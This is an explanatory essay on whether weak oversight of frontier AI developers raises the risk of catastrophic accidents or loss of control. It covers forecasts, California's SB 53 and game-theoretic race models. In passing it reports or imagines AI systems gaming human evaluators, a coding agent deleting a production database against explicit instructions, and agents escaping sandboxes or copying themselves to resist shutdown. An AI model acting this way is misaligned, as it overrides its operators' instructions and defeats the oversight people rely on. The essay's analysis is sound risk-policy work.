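# Weak checks on AI development and the fear of a catastrophic accident or uncontrollable breakout

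## What is the fear, and what would have to be true?

Each year, the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group forecasts the political dangers it considers most likely to occur in the coming months. *The Top Risks of 2025* (2025), published on 6 January, ranked artificial intelligence (AI) eighth out of ten risks. In the chapter on AI, Bremmer and Kupchan (2025), the firm's president and chairman, predicted that companies would build more powerful systems faster and under weaker outside restraint. As they did so, "the risks of a catastrophic accident or an uncontrollable AI 'breakout' will grow".

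The fear is that AI developers are doing something dangerous while fewer people can stop them, and that this makes two kinds of disaster more likely. One is a very large accident. The other is that an AI system escapes its developers' control and nobody can regain control of it.

Bremmer and Kupchan claim that the risk is growing but don't say how large it is. A rise from one in a million to two in a million would fit their claim. They also name several causes at once, and more capable systems might raise the risk even if every check stayed the same. Someone who fears weak checks in particular has to believe that, with the same technology developed at the same pace, fewer checks would mean more danger.

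### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyse rather than do a single job. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies the term to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). It classes a frontier developer as "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the law's jurisdiction, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer then has no practical way to recall the copies.

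An agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using software tools. It might search a company's files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Because an agent acts on other computer systems, its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its output. Developers therefore often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting other systems. They also add safeguards, technical measures that block or flag dangerous behaviour by a model, such as a filter that blocks answers about growing a pathogen or a monitoring program that alerts an engineer when an agent tries to open a file it should not access.

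Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. The term does not imply malice or consciousness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes two ways misalignment can arise. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. Second, the model may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That error is harmless in a game, but the worry is that an agent with access to a bank or a power grid could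 make the same sort of error.

A check is anything outside a development team's own judgement that can detect, delay, stop or punish risky AI development. Checks include laws, regulators, courts, auditors, insurers, company boards, employees who object, journalists, and third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models or investigate incidents. Checks act on the people who build a model, unlike safeguards, which act on the model itself. For example, a regulator that orders a company to repair a leaky sandbox is a check, and the sandbox is a safeguard.

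### Accident, containment failure, breakout, loss of control

A catastrophic accident is unintended mass harm from an AI system, whether or not the system escapes human control. Suppose that hospitals across a country let an AI system set drug doses, and a software update makes it misread children's weights. Hundreds of children die before staff notice the pattern. The system never exceeded its permissions, and any hospital could have switched it off. Some of Bremmer and Kupchan's examples also involve no escape, such as AI trading agents whose interactions cascade into a market failure.

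In a containment failure, an AI system acts outside the environment or limits that people set for it, but people later stop it. For example, a company might leave an agent running in a sandbox over a weekend. The agent finds a badly configured connection, logs in to another department's server and uses it to finish its task faster. On Monday an engineer notices the bill and shuts the agent down.

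A breakout is a containment failure that people cannot reverse. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to rented machines in a dozen countries under stolen names, so that whenever engineers shut down one group of copies, another group started more. The press often uses "breakout" for any containment failure, including those an engineer soon stops. Only the narrower sense fits the word "uncontrollable" in the Eurasia Group warning.

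Loss of control is a broader term still, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A breakout could lead to this, but so could gradual dependence. For example, a government might hand tax collection, benefit payments and the electricity grid to AI systems over twenty years, while the officials who knew how to do the work retire. Ministers who then wanted to change course would be unable to switch the systems off without blacking out the country, even though no system had escaped.

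Researchers distinguish these routes but name them differently. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control and focus on the active form, in which systems undermine oversight. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial from accidental loss of control. Its accidental form includes groups of AI systems that interact too fast for people to step in, as well as slow over-dependence. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects the onset to be gradual.

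The official definitions differ on whether loss of control must be permanent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the risk is that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the International AI Safety Report, there must also be no clear path back to control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a case where this difference matters. An AI coding system wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. That could count as loss of control under the European definition but not under the other, because people regained control easily. In the terms used above, it was a containment failure. Stix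 and colleagues worry that loose definitions will produce cases of "crying wolf", which would teach the public to treat serious loss of control as speculation.

### How bad is "catastrophic"?

California has put a number on it. Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a model, or its use, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

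- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, in either case without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 is a political choice; an earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. The list of conduct matters as much as the number. The definition covers a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen, even though that is not an accident. The dosing system in the hospital example passes the threshold for deaths but would probably still fall outside the definition, because it didn't help with a weapon or evade anyone, and an unintended dosing error is hard to describe as murder or assault. The statute is therefore useful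 here mainly for setting a minimum level of harm, and less so for describing how the harm comes about.

Other writers use a much higher threshold. Chin reserves "catastrophic" for widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, are a subset of catastrophic risks in this definition. Human extinction would mean about eight billion deaths, roughly 160 million times the Californian figure.

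Much of the literature on loss of control concerns events nearer the top of that range. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The mildest would cause about $30 billion in damage, thirty times the property threshold in SB 53. Half of these estimates rest on the team's own rough calculations, so the exact sums deserve little weight, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were far off. Evidence for one end of the scale is therefore poor evidence for the other, and a person can think it quite likely that an AI system will one day kill 60 people and still find extinction far-fetched.

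### Five steps

The warning about weak checks holds only if four separate things are true, and the usual policy conclusion depends on a fifth.

1. Outside checks on AI development are weak or getting weaker. Bremmer's own short version, in CBS News' *International leadership, Trump's presidency and AI named as geopolitical risks for 2025* (2025), was that regulation is not keeping up with innovation. Bengio and colleagues found a year later that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. A lawyer might be the natural sceptic here. SB 53 became law almost nine months after the Eurasia Group forecast, and Brookings describes it as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into duties with penalties attached. On this view the checks were thin in January 2025 and have thickened since.

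2. Weak checks lead developers to take more risk. The economic argument is that a disaster would be largely an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide. Bengio and colleagues add that companies may come under pressure to spend less on safeguards when these are expensive or slow to develop. A sceptic with a business background would answer that a company whose model causes a disaster stands to lose its customers and perhaps its existence, so that it has reason to be careful without any regulator. It is a point in this sceptic's favour that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when few laws made them do so. The California Legislature acknowledged such voluntary frameworks in its findings on SB 53, and concluded all the same that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient.

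3. AI systems can fail badly or get loose. Failing badly takes little more than an error in a system that many people rely on. Getting loose takes more. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. The sceptics at this step tend to be technical. Some researchers hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues themselves judged that current systems could not sustain the long autonomous operation that such scenarios need, but they wrote before that summer's containment failures.

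4. The result could be catastrophic. An emergency planner may fully expect AI systems to fail and sometimes to slip their limits, and yet expect the damage to stay small because operators keep backups and can cut the power. A different doubter objects only to the top of the scale. Bremmer and Kupchan report that European policymakers had come to play down talk of existential risk as a distraction from nearer concerns such as lost jobs and intellectual property. That attitude is compatible with taking a $1 billion accident seriously.

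5. Stronger checks would lower the chance. Bremmer and Kupchan name the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen among the Silicon Valley figures who see guardrails as cumbersome and as a handicap in the competition with China. Someone can hold that view without denying the danger, for instance by thinking that a less careful rival would simply take the lead. There is also a doubt about timing, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

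Someone who rejects the third or fourth step has no catastrophe of this kind to fear, and the state of the checks hardly matters. Someone who rejects the first or second can still be very afraid of AI, but must attribute the danger to the technology or how people use it rather than to missing oversight. The fifth step is the easiest to assume without argument. Removing a check that works may well raise the risk, but that does not mean a new law would lower it.

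## How do geopolitical risk assessments present it?

Eurasia Group has put AI on its list of top risks every year since 2023. Each time the firm said governments were doing too little to govern the technology, but the harm it expected kept changing. It treated a catastrophic accident or a breakout as a main worry only in 2025.

| Year | Rank | Title | Main harms expected | Accidents and loss of control |
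|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | Weapons of mass disruption | Disinformation, political manipulation, surveillance | Absent |
| 2024 | 4 | Ungoverned AI | Disinformation, spread of powerful models | Accidents in passing |
| 2025 | 8 | AI unbound | Accidents, breakout, market manipulation | Central |
| 2026 | 8 | AI eats its users | Companies exploiting their users for revenue | Set aside |

### Four years of Top Risks

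Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023), published about a month after ChatGPT's public release, is about misuse. It warns that populist politicians would run cheap armies of human-like bots, Russia would aim influence operations at NATO countries, and China would tighten surveillance of its own citizens. Trolls or activists could fake a mass revolt of customers against a company. Nearly all of these harms require someone who intends them. But the firm already blamed a lack of guardrails, and found it ironic that American openness had let the tools spread until they threatened American democracy.

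A year later, Eurasia Group's *Ungoverned AI* (2024) focused on weak governance and gave four reasons why rules would lag behind the technology. Governments would settle for the little they could all agree on. Their attention would drift to wars and the economy. Companies and states would abandon voluntary commitments that became burdensome. And models would improve faster than anyone could write rules for them. The report still expected mostly deliberate harms: disinformation in a year when four billion people were due to vote, and the spread of powerful models to new states, companies and rogue actors. It mentioned accidents in only half a sentence, which said that open-weight models would make them more likely. It also warned that a "systemic crisis" would become more probable the longer AI went ungoverned, but did not describe one.

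AI then fell in the ranking just as the language about it became more alarming. CBS News noted that it dropped from the top five to eighth place in 2025, the year Bremmer and Kupchan wrote of a breakout.

The 2026 list no longer includes the breakout. Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) expected AI companies, under pressure from investors, to copy the worst habits of social media. The companies would slip advertising into conversations, sell erotica to keep people hooked and build companions that exploit users' insecurities. They wrote that the threat was "not superhuman machines" but a decline in people's ability to think, feel and socialise. The firm's press release (Eurasia Group, 2026) calls this the "near-term" threat, which leaves open the possibility of worse later.

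Bremmer and Kupchan still complained about governance. In the overview, they called the AI boom the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created, and wrote that it came with "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination". Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026) highlighted that line in its report on the list. The chapter treats the absence of rules as a scenario that the firm had warned about a year earlier and that had since come true. The firm therefore still saw weak governance as the cause, but changed its mind about which of its effects belonged on the list.

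It never explained the change, but one passage hints at a reason. In 2025 the fear of an accident rested on AI systems moving into hospitals, finance and other critical services. In 2026 the same two men reported that models were still too unreliable for uses where errors are costly, and that only about 10% of US firms used AI to produce goods and services. If adoption is slow where an accident would do the most harm, the risk of a catastrophe there also grows more slowly. Slow adoption would not prevent a containment failure inside an AI company, however, because that could happen without any customers using the system.

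### The argument of 2025

Bremmer and Kupchan begin the chapter containing the breakout warning with politics, predicting that the few existing frameworks would erode during the year. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and the repeal would threaten safety-testing procedures and measures for transparency and accountability. California's governor had blocked SB 1047, a bill that would have required risk assessments before the release of models costing more than $100 million to train. Other states were passing a patchwork of rules, but in the firm's view none was strong enough to replace the Californian bill in addressing extreme risks.

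The European Union had passed the world's most comprehensive AI law but was showing signs of regretting it. The summit series that Britain had launched as the "AI Safety Summit" was due to meet in Paris as the "AI Action Summit", with more emphasis on growth. Open-weight models, many with minimal safeguards, were spreading to personal devices, where even a government that wanted to control them would struggle to find the copies.

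The assessments identified the relationship between the United States and China as the biggest danger. The two governments had needed more than a year just to agree that AI should stay out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Growing distrust would make any serious agreement on AI safety unlikely, and the race to build more capable models would speed up.

The chapter turns to the technology only after this. New agents would pursue goals with little supervision, and the most advanced models would show increasing signs of resistance to human control. Meanwhile, companies and public bodies would be connecting such systems to critical infrastructure, so an error could do more damage. One of the firm's examples is an AI system that optimises supply chains and accidentally causes shortages of essential goods.

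The political half of this argument is much better supported than the technical half, because readers can check the laws, people and negotiations in it. The breakout claim is not backed by any experiment, incident or account of how a system would get out or stay out. The chapter's only chart plots the scores of OpenAI's models on a reasoning benchmark, which is evidence of growing ability but not of escape. The checks are also poorly matched to the accidents. The executive order and SB 1047 dealt largely with the developers of the most powerful models, but a logistics company that trusts an ordinary AI system too much might cause shortages whether or not such rules existed.

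### How the forecasts turned out

The firm's forecast for American federal policy proved right almost at once. Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, two weeks after the list appeared, and Congress passed no comprehensive AI law that year. The forecast was partly right about Europe. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, although the act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply in August.

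In September, California passed SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047. Bremmer and Kupchan had acknowledged that SB 1047 might make a comeback, and SB 53 was roughly that. Its passage is hard to reconcile with a year of steady erosion in checks on AI.

*Top risks of 2025, reviewed*, from the firm's own media arm, GZERO Media, called the predicted breakdown between Washington and Beijing the least accurate forecast on the list. Relations did collapse, but "far more briefly than expected", according to GZERO Media's *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025), because Trump backed off once China retaliated. The error matters for the AI chapter, which had identified that relationship as the greatest danger. The narrower prediction that the two governments would reach no major agreement on AI safety in 2025 was correct. They failed to reach one even as tensions eased, which suggests that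 hostility was not the only obstacle.

Bremmer and Kupchan ended the chapter with their boldest forecast, which was that, given the incentives to build ever more powerful systems, meaningful constraints would probably appear only when developers ran into hard limits on data, compute (the processing power needed to train and run models), energy or funding. SB 53 became law while money was still pouring into the industry, so a legal constraint arrived without any such limit. Whether it was a meaningful one is open to argument, because the law mostly requires disclosure and incident reports and does not cap what a company may build. The forecast holds up only if a constraint has to slow development to count as meaningful, rather than just create a legal duty.

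In 2025 the forecast treated a shortage of money as one of the few things that might restrain developers. By 2026 Bremmer and Kupchan were arguing that the need to satisfy investors would push companies into more harmful products. Both could be true, since a company that fears running out of money may cut corners before it runs out and stops training larger models. Financial pressure therefore cannot simply be treated as a substitute for regulation.

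GZERO Media called AI the hardest risk on the 2025 list to evaluate, because so much development happens out of view. It concluded that the forecast "may have been a bit early" because China had been able to make the Trump administration allow chip exports and the Communist Party seemed able to contain any disruption AI caused to China's politics. Neither reason has much to do with whether an AI system might cause mass harm or escape. The difficulty of evaluating the risk supports the claim about weak checks better than the claim about disasters, because if a political risk firm with good contacts cannot tell whether the danger grew over a year, outside scrutiny is thin.

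The firm reached a similar verdict the year before. GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* found that AI had distorted politics in Romania, South Korea and Pakistan, but judged that the technology was still at an early stage and would cause far greater disruption later. A prediction is hard to prove wrong if each year's review calls it early. The reviews are also not independent, and the writer of this one disclosed having contributed to the Top Risks reports for 20 years. It is easier to check a more precise claim, such as Eurasia Group's expectation in 2024 that OpenAI would release GPT-5 that year. The model came out in August 2025.

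The firm dropped uncontrolled AI from its main worries in its January 2026 list, and the year's containment failures came that summer. Its 2020 list had similarly missed the coronavirus. GZERO Media (2020) later recalled that news of the virus had hardly spread beyond Chinese social media when that list appeared. Annual lists are poor at identifying events whose first signs are technical or medical and not yet political.

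### What the ranking can measure

In a video about the 2026 list, Bremmer said Eurasia Group ranks risks by "the impact, the likelihood and the imminence, altogether", and includes only those with global implications, according to AlterNet's *'Undoing its own global order'*. It publishes no weights for the three criteria and no probability for the AI risk. The forecast covers one year, and the firm names investors, companies and the public as its audience. An investor deciding where to build a factory this year has good reason to care more about tariffs than about an unlikely disaster in 2031.

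With such a method, a rare catastrophe can become more likely without rising in the ranking. Suppose a trade dispute has an 80% chance of happening this year and would cost $50 billion, while an AI accident has a 1% chance and would cost $1 trillion. Multiplying cost by chance gives an expected loss of $40 billion for the dispute and $10 billion for the accident, so the dispute ranks higher. If weaker checks doubled the chance of the accident to 2%, its expected loss would rise to $20 billion, still below the dispute's. AI could therefore stay in eighth place while the danger doubled. It could also fall from fourth to eighth without becoming any safer, if wars and tariffs became more pressing.

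For the same reason, the low rank doesn't refute the fear of a breakout. People who fear one usually worry about a period longer than twelve months, and about harm so large that even a small chance of it matters.

Bremmer (2024), in *10 biggest world threats of 2024, ranked*, said that one purpose of the series is accountability, because the firm sets out its thinking in January and people can check it afterwards. This works when he makes a specific forecast. In *10 biggest world threats of 2025, ranked*, Bremmer (2025) put the chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine that year at "more than 50-50", and none came. About AI, he said that the danger was coming faster than people think and that "we're only gonna realize it when the crises hit". If a year passes without a crisis, nobody can judge whether he was right, because his warning is consistent with both a quiet year and a bad one.

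The firm also has its own interests, since it sells advice on instability, and Bremmer was a member of the United Nations advisory group on AI when he was calling for stronger global governance. These interests don't make the analysis wrong, and his closeness to policymakers may be why the forecast about American regulation was so good. The list is decent evidence of where government policy is heading, but weak evidence of how AI systems will behave under that policy.

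### How other assessments frame the danger

The firm mainly blamed misuse in 2023, weak institutions and the rivalry between the United States and China in 2025, and commercial pressure on unregulated companies in 2026. Other organisations assign blame differently, partly because they ask a different question.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 1,300 experts from academia, business, government, international organisations and civil society. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, they estimated how severe each of 33 global risks would be over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th at two years and fifth at ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two horizons. The Forum stresses that the report "does not offer predictions".

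In a separate question, 4% of respondents chose AI as the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026, which placed it eighth. This doesn't contradict the severity results, because respondents rated the severity of every risk but could pick only one as the most likely crisis. The rankings in the middle of the table depend on a handful of answers, since 4% of 1,300 people is only about 50 and one percentage point is about 13.

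The World Economic Forum suggests two explanations for the 30th place. Respondents may think that harm from AI is still distant, or they may have counted it under other headings, such as disinformation or armed conflict. The second possibility makes the ranking hard to interpret, since a cyberattack by an AI agent, for example, could go under AI, cyber insecurity or damage to critical infrastructure. The survey also has no separate entry for an accident or a breakout, so even the fifth place at ten years doesn't measure how many respondents fear either, and some may have been thinking of lost jobs.

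The World Economic Forum's chapter "AI at large" covers labour markets, societies and military uses over the coming decade, with prominent attention to jobs. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business* reports one of its scenarios, in which AI displaces workers, inequality grows, consumers spend less and the economy shrinks even as productivity soars. It also quotes a warning that the convergence of machine learning and quantum computing "may lead to situations in which humans lose control". In this account, the main cause is the technology itself, as it accelerates and spreads through the economy. Rivalry between states makes matters worse, since the World Economic Forum expects progress in AI and quantum computing to have cascading effects as geoeconomic confrontation rises. The survey covers misuse separately, as disinformation.

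The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) matches the claim about weak checks more closely. The think tank published it in May after workshops with more than 300 participants. It uses a formula from national security: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. A threat is an actor with the intention and ability to do harm. A vulnerability is a weakness the threat can exploit, for example in software, in a team that relies on a machine, or in a regulator. The consequence is the harm that follows. Because the three factors are multiplied, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large if AI raised each of them by half.

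In this scheme, a weak check is a vulnerability, one of three factors, and fixing it reduces the risk in proportion. The Federation of American Scientists places the danger in the interaction between increasingly capable tools and the institutions that use them. It therefore attributes the risk to weak institutions and the technology together, with misuse as one source of threat. It adds that loss of control complicates the scheme, because a badly supervised AI system could itself become the threat. The danger would then no longer be clearly separate from the safeguard against it. None of the three factors has an agreed unit, so the formula helps to sort arguments but cannot determine how big the risk is.

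The Federation of American Scientists also sorts the people who disagree about AI into camps. Some regard the current excitement as a mirage and worry about fraud and wasted capital. Others expect a powerful but normal technology, whose dangers come from careless use and from giving more people new abilities. A third camp expects autonomous systems that may escape human control. Eurasia Group's 2025 warning of a breakout belongs with the third camp. Its 2026 chapter is much closer to the "normal technology" view, though it also discusses a possible stock market crash, a concern of the mirage camp. The firm had mainly adopted a different view of the technology, but someone who read only its annual lists could conclude that the evidence on loss of control had changed.

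The Federation's funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from AI and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in development. The report says that its views are not necessarily those of the funder, and it takes the less alarmed camps seriously.

The British government published *Frontier AI: Capabilities and Risks* in October 2023 as a discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit. The paper divides the dangers into harms to society, misuse and loss of control. Many experts, it reports, thought loss of control very unlikely, while others considered it a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic. The paper attributes the danger partly to the technology, because developers did not know how to make models reliably safe in open-ended use or how to test them thoroughly. It also attributes the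 danger to weak institutions, because there were no established safety standards and a company that adopted strict ones alone might fall behind its competitors.

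## Why would weak checks make a disaster more likely?

The British government warned that a company might fall behind its competitors if it adopted strict standards alone. Even a company with no competitors could take more risk than the public would accept, because other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Developers also largely judge the safety of their own models, which makes it easy for them to discount bad news.

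### Who pays for an accident

Suppose a developer's work has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost society $100 billion. The developer could halve this chance by installing a safety measure for $100 million. The measure would save society $500 million in expectation (0.5% of $100 billion), five times its cost.

If the company is worth $10 billion, however, its owners can lose no more than that, because bankruptcy wipes out any larger claim. The measure therefore reduces their expected loss by only $50 million (0.5% of $10 billion), so they decline to spend $100 million on it. They can decide this without being reckless or wrong about the odds.

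The measure would pay for itself if the owners stood to lose at least $20 billion, so a very large company might buy it even if no regulator required it. This supports the business sceptic's view that companies with a lot to lose have reason to be careful. But that view holds only for accidents that are small relative to the company, and nobody would be left to sue the company after an accident that killed most of humanity.

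Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, but a court cannot collect more than the company has. Even under the strictest liability law, the measure would still save a company worth $10 billion only $50 million. A company worth $200 billion that expected to lose in court would save the full $500 million, so it would buy the measure. If it thought victims had only a one in ten chance of winning, its expected saving would fall to $50 million.

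Compulsory insurance avoids the problem of bankruptcy. If an insurer had to cover the full $100 billion and charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $1 billion without the measure and $500 million with it. The company would then spend $100 million on the measure to save $500 million on the premium. But the insurer must be able to estimate the risk and verify that the company uses the measure. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless companies the same.

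A regulator could also require the measure, but it would have to know which measure works. Ignoring the rule would leave the company $50 million better off, so if inspectors caught one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter it. No accident at a frontier developer has yet tested this reasoning, but it needs few assumptions beyond a cap on what the company can lose.

### A race in which caution costs speed

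The best-known model of competition in AI, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its project has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of disaster.

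A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to the team than losing, so this is an expected gain of about 0.008. The team also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. Lowering safety therefore leaves the team about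 0.003 better off, and the other team has the same incentive.

The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team has a 25% chance of success. If both had chosen full safety, each would have had a 50% chance of success. With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1.

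The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If a rule stopped both teams from going below 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall to 10% and each team's chance of success would rise to 45%. Both teams would welcome the rule if it bound them equally, but neither would follow it alone.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
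|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make this race more dangerous. However, extra teams can make it slightly safer when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

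Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risk when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams without this information all choose the same, more cautious level of safety. If real companies behaved this way, rules that force developers to reveal their progress could do harm.

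### What later models change

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about information, finding that mutual restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, they race. If it is high, only mutual restraint is stable, and in between either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

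The two models differ because the teams in the older one choose their safety level only once. They can use information to decide how much risk to take, but they can't respond to a rival's move. Real developers make such choices repeatedly, so the newer result is probably the better guide to disclosure rules. But it is less reassuring about restraint than it first appears, because its firms count only their own lost profits. A risk low enough for them to keep racing might still be far too high for everyone else.

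Companies may race even when they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. As the number of companies grows, they shift resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number, they still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each of them. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the university school where two of the three economists work, dropping out would not protect a company from a disaster caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

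In the same model, companies with few competitors put some of any extra resources into safety, so regulators who limit computing power could make the race more dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition from the externality. The paper models three developers passing through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

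These numbers are illustrative, and Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario, but the comparisons between policies are more interesting. If the contest for commercial leadership is removed first and the externality second, the contest accounts for more than 90% of the difference in risk. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65%, and that falls to 44% if the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Forcing every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. A single developer that slows down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially. In this model, then, a check that doesn't slow development leaves most of the danger in place.

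A check can also deter unsafe work through the risk of exposure. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a repeated race in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but others may discover a team's unsafe work and refuse to use its products. If cutting corners doubles a team's speed, it would take two thirds of the market against one careful rival, instead of half. A one in four chance of exposure in each round brings its expected share back to half. If precautions also cost money, the chance of exposure has to be higher to remove the advantage of cutting corners.

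### Do companies really face such a race?

To subtract safety from capability is to assume that caution always slows a team down. In the discussion *AI arms race* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that AI systems need some safety to work in the real world at all. For example, customers will avoid a coding agent that deletes their databases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise lists the benefits of reliable systems, along with liability and coordination, among the things that can stop competition from reducing safety.

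The objection is strong for faults that customers notice, but weaker for precautions such as isolating an agent during training or waiting another month for test results. Customers see the delay and the price, but not the accident that the precaution prevented. Competition may therefore make products more reliable without reducing the rarest and worst dangers.

The race may also have more than one winner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models at the same time, so companies have earned money without coming first. Armstrong and colleagues call this lower enmity. In their model, if a rival's success still leaves a team with half the value of winning, the risk with two teams drops from 50% to zero when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. But companies do know something about their own strength, and in that case the risk is still 42% or 56%. Much depends on whether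 the market will stay open to several companies or whether one of them could use AI to speed up its own research and leave the others behind, which past sales can't show.

### Judging one's own risk

A developer knows more about its models than anyone outside because it has the internal test results, the records of what agents did during training, and the models it has not released. It also loses money if a model is judged too dangerous. The review *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement, in which developers define what safety means, assess whether they meet their own standards, and interpret the results.

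A team that chooses its own safety tests can make bad decisions without anyone lying. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model four times out of five. If the team can run three independent versions of the test and rely on the most reassuring result, a dangerous model has a 49% chance of passing (1 − 0.8³) instead of 20%. Each version may be defensible, and the team may sincerely believe that the ones it discarded were badly designed. An outside evaluator who sets the test in advance removes that choice.

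Test results leave room for interpretation. In a review of more than two years of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A company with less money or a closer rival could have decided from the same results that it didn't need them.

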